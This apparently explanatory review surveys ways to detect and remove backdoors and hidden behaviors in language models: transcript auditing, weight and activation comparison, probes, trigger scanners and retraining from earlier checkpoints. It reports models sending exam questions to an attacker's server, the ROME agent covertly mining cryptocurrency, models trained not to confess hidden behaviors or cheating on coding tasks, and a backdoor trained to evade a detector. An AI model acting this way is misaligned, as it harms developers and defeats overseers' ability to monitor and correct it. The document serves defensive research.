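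Testers can search for a behavior they are worried about without knowing what triggers it. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes a tool, SURF, that starts from a plain-language description of a failure. It tries prompts with different combinations of attributes and concentrates on the combinations that produce the failure. SURF needs only the model's outputs, but testers have to think of the failure first.

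### Reading the training transcripts

Transcripts from RL contain any unwanted action that occurred during it, but existing tools may miss it. Lai and colleagues checked 409 attempts, a 1% sample from a Claude Haiku 4.5 run, with Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It flagged 13 responses, none of which was a call to the attacker's server. Llama Guard looks for toxic and harmful content, which doesn't include sending an exam question to a server.

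The researchers also used Claude Haiku as an auditor and refined its instructions several times. The final instructions described the problem almost exactly, asking it to flag requests to outside addresses that weren't part of the task. In a 1% sample, only one of the best version's 22 flags was a true case, a precision of 4.5%. With so few flags, the true precision could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 23%. Precision doesn't measure how many calls the auditor missed. At the same flagging rate, the full run would have produced about 2,200 flags for someone to read.

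Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably have caught these, and they recommend monitoring tool use during and after RL. An ordinary program could do much of this monitoring by counting every command and network address in the transcripts. All the calls went to the attacker's server, so the count for its address would have risen as the behavior spread.

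Network records have revealed behavior that other monitoring missed. Lai and colleagues cite ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba. During RL, ROME opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The developers learned of this from firewall alerts.

Judging an action by itself is often not enough to detect a backdoor, because the same network request can be legitimate or malicious depending on what the user asked for. Boisvert, Puri and Drouin report in *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* that two guardrail models failed to detect their backdoored agents' data leaks. If the trigger never came up during training, even a perfect reviewer would find no sign of the behavior in the transcripts.

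### Comparing checkpoints

Comparing the checkpoints' weights or activations can reveal a backdoor even if no test prompt sets it off. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) subtracts the weights of a trusted earlier version from those of the suspect model, then measures how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary.

Ordinary training produces high scores for some tokens too. The token rankings of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how far each score exceeds the average across several clean models trained from the same starting point. For a backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:", the top token out of 49,152 was "ledger".

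An attacker who controls the training objective can defeat this method. When Khilar added the score to the training loss as a penalty, the method no longer identified the trigger, but the backdoor still worked every time. Someone who only supplies environments couldn't do this directly, because the developer sets the loss. The tests also used small models with backdoors implanted by SFT, so they don't show whether the method would work on a large model after RL.

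*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares activations instead. The researchers train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. The researchers then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and rank those prompts by how much the two models' activations differ.

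Prompts related to the trigger tend to rank high even when they don't contain it. One backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and milder prompts about Harry Potter also ranked high. For eight backdoored models, the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts scored between 0.30 and 0.80 on a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order gets about 0.02 or less. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, and a developer who doesn't know what to look for might not have such prompts.

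The method also worked on a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks from RL and training on invented documents. It is one of the few checks researchers have tried on a behavior strengthened by rewards.

Comparing a model with a reference model can miss a behavior that both share. *SpecGuard* (2026), which compares a model's output with the predictions of a smaller model, warns that an attack may go unnoticed if both models have learned the same backdoor. *BackFlush* (2026) similarly criticizes an earlier method for treating poisoning from early in training as normal. A developer who compares each checkpoint only with the previous one will find what the latest training stage changed, but will miss a behavior that was already there.

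### Probes that read activations

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations to score, for instance, how likely the model is to misbehave on the current input. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tried such probes on the *Sleeper Agents* models. The probes detected the backdoors even though they were fitted on examples that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes this to the trigger changing the activations so strongly that triggered and ordinary inputs were easy to separate.

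Matsuoka reports an AUROC above 99%, which means the probe scores a randomly chosen triggered input higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. But even a very accurate probe produces mostly false alarms when the trigger is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered inputs and falsely flags 1% of the others. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, only about 1% of the alarms will be real.

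Other triggers may be harder to detect. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), every method tested did well on a simple, thoroughly learned trigger, with an AUROC above 0.94. On a complex, context-dependent trigger, two methods based on activations did little better than guessing, while the paper's own method, which doesn't rely on activation patterns, was almost perfect.

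A probe can only detect a trigger that appears in the input, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for certifying one before release. It also doesn't necessarily identify what the developer should remove. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that made models switch to French or German. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly but didn't control the switch. Disabling certain other features suppressed it.

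### Searching for an unknown trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that builds on the observation that backdoored models often memorize the examples that implanted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and samples what it writes with 510 different settings. It collects strings that recur in this text, scores them by how they affect the model's attention and output, and tests whether any of the ten best changes the model's behavior.

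The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) assume that the developer knows which behavior to worry about. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their most successful search added each of about 24,000 tokens to a set of prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the behavior appeared. The researchers included the real trigger among the candidates, so this tests only whether the search can recognize a trigger it is given. Methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the real one.

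*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a detection method that needs access only to a model's outputs. The method feeds each output back to the model as the next input and checks whether the backdoor activates.

| Study | Backdoors tested | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 41 models that output a fixed phrase | 36 | none in 13 clean models |
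| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 6 models that write insecure code | 5 | – |
| Hughes and colleagues | 28 combinations of model and attack | trigger ranked first in 14 | many on some models |
| Khilar | 14 backdoors in small models | a trigger token ranked first in all 14 | none in 6 clean models, after correcting for the size of the weight changes |
| Output-to-input loops | 6 models | 2.16% of iterations | 2 in 1,185 clean iterations |

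False triggers were the main problem for Hughes and colleagues. In one model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the answer, so it meant nothing that the real trigger ranked first. They could filter out most false triggers by measuring how each token affected the link between the model's weights and the behavior. They also point out that a model is suspicious anyway if almost any odd token can disrupt it.

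Some backdoors have no exact trigger to find. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor to activate on various names for Joe Biden, and it also activated on Donald Trump and Barack Obama. That breadth could make a backdoor easier to discover by accident. Another backdoor made models speak negatively of one famous person whenever the conversation turned to that person, with no special word in the prompt.

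Microsoft's scanner may work less well on behaviors learned from rewards. RL usually trains a model on its own responses, not on the prompts, so the model may never memorize a trigger that appears in a prompt. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of the memorization that the scanner relies on, even in a backdoor implanted by SFT.

An AI agent can also investigate a model without knowing which behavior to look for. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations, or 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many different openings for the model to continue.

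Tools that read or altered the models' activations helped less. The best tool also lost most of its benefit on models that had learned their behavior from demonstrations and then gone through the stronger form of training against confession. Every model had a hidden behavior, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would report one in a model that had none.

### More safety training and targeted unlearning

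A developer can do more safety training with few resources and without knowing the trigger. The main danger is that this training can suppress a behavior on the tested inputs without removing it. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) used SFT to implant backdoors that made an 8-billion-parameter Llama comply with harmful requests, then compared more safety training with other remedies.

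| Treatment | Random string as trigger | Shakespearean style as trigger | Sentence structure as trigger | Helpfulness (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.0–5.3 |
| SFT on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.3–5.4 |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.2–5.4 |

SFT on refusals didn't make the model less helpful, but it left the backdoor that responds to Shakespearean style almost intact. CROW nearly eliminated one SFT backdoor in Guo and colleagues' experiment but barely worked here, so a remedy that succeeds on one backdoor may fail on another. BEEAR, which relies on triggers shifting a model's internal representations fairly uniformly, almost destroyed the model's helpfulness in one case.

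The dummy backdoor method is a form of targeted unlearning for cases where the developer doesn't know the trigger. The developer implants a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same harmful effect, then trains the model to refuse when that trigger appears. Both backdoors change the model's activations in similar ways, so removing the known one also weakens the unknown one. The main experiments used only 200 examples for each step. Helpfulness fell slightly for Llama and Qwen, but Mistral's score fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

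This remedy can fail if the developer guesses the wrong kind of behavior. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users didn't reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues suggest implanting and removing several dummy backdoors at once, though this would take more resources. They didn't test backdoors that an attacker had designed to work differently inside the model. The low activation rates could also mean that the backdoor was suppressed rather than removed, so a developer would still have to check whether light retraining brings it back.

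Deleting parts of the network is riskier. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of the attention heads, backdoors against refusal became about half as active, and the models' general knowledge scores fell by about a quarter. But when they removed 90% of the network, backdoors that made answers negative became more active, and general knowledge scores fell to the level of guessing.

### A trusted final stage

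Ending with a trusted stage adds a round of training and may weaken skills learned earlier. SFT on clean data has eroded some backdoors, but it can have no effect on a backdoor whose trigger isn't in that data, as in Bouger and colleagues' control runs on about 84 million tokens of ordinary text.

### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

A developer can return to a checkpoint from before the behavior entered and retrain without the suspect suite. The retrained weights never learned the behavior, so the developer doesn't have to work out whether later training removed it or only suppressed it. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) gives some indirect support for restarting. A trait that could grow over repeated rounds of DPO stopped growing when each round started from the initial model.

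Undoing only part of the change may not remove the behavior. After Khilar reset every weight the detection method had examined to its earlier value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

The developer needs to have kept a checkpoint from before the model trained on the suspect suite. Storing one is inexpensive because a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. The main drawbacks are that the developer has to repeat every stage after that checkpoint and loses whatever useful skills the suite taught. The data for those stages also has to be clean, so it can't include examples written by the compromised model.

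Finally, the developer has to know when the behavior entered the model. A reliable test for the behavior can make this quick. With 64 saved checkpoints, the developer can test the middle one, then keep halving the remaining range, and find the first affected checkpoint in about six rounds, provided the behavior stays visible once it has entered.

The behavior that Lai and colleagues studied doesn't meet that condition. After SFT it was still so rare that a test of 500 questions could easily have missed it. The RL data was clean, and the behavior was already in the checkpoint from just before RL. A developer who saw the rate jump during RL might blame one RL suite and retrain from that checkpoint without it, but the remaining suites could amplify the behavior again.

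A behavior can also originate before post-training. *Intervention-Certified Amplification* (2026) deleted every marker for a block of Python code from a small model's post-training examples. The model still wrote code as if to run it on 29% of math problems, three times the rate after ordinary GRPO, although nothing ran the code. The habit came from pretraining, so removing the suspect examples couldn't prevent it. A developer who retrains from an earlier checkpoint therefore still has to repeat the targeted test that first revealed the behavior.
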